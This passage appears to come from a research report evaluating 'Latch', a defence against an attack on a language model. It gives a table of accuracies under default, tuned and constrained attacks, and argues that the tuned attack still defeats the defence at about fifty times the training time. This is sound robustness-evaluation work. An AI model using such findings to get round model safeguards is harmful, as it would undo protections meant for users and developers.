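|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Default attack, one seed | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Mean of 40 runs | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Maximum | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Constrained maximum | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Winning model on new questions | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Constrained maximum, 100 steps | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Constrained maximum, 300 steps | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Success with new seeds | 20 of 20, at 100 steps | 4 of 20, at 1,000 steps |
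| Expected training time per success | 2 minutes | 100 minutes |

A developer who published only the default attack could say that Latch removes almost 90% of the harm. The constrained maximum refutes that claim, and the result holds on new questions. A single rerun of the winning configuration would probably have failed, and the evaluator might then have concluded that the first success was a fluke.

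Latch still makes the attack slower. An attacker who knows the best settings needs five 20-minute runs on average, compared with one two-minute run for the undefended model. This 50-fold increase is uncertain, because 4 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a success rate from 6 to 44 percent, or an expected time between 45 minutes and about six hours. Latch fails within its stated limits, but it increases the time needed for a successful attack from minutes to probably an hour or more on one GPU.
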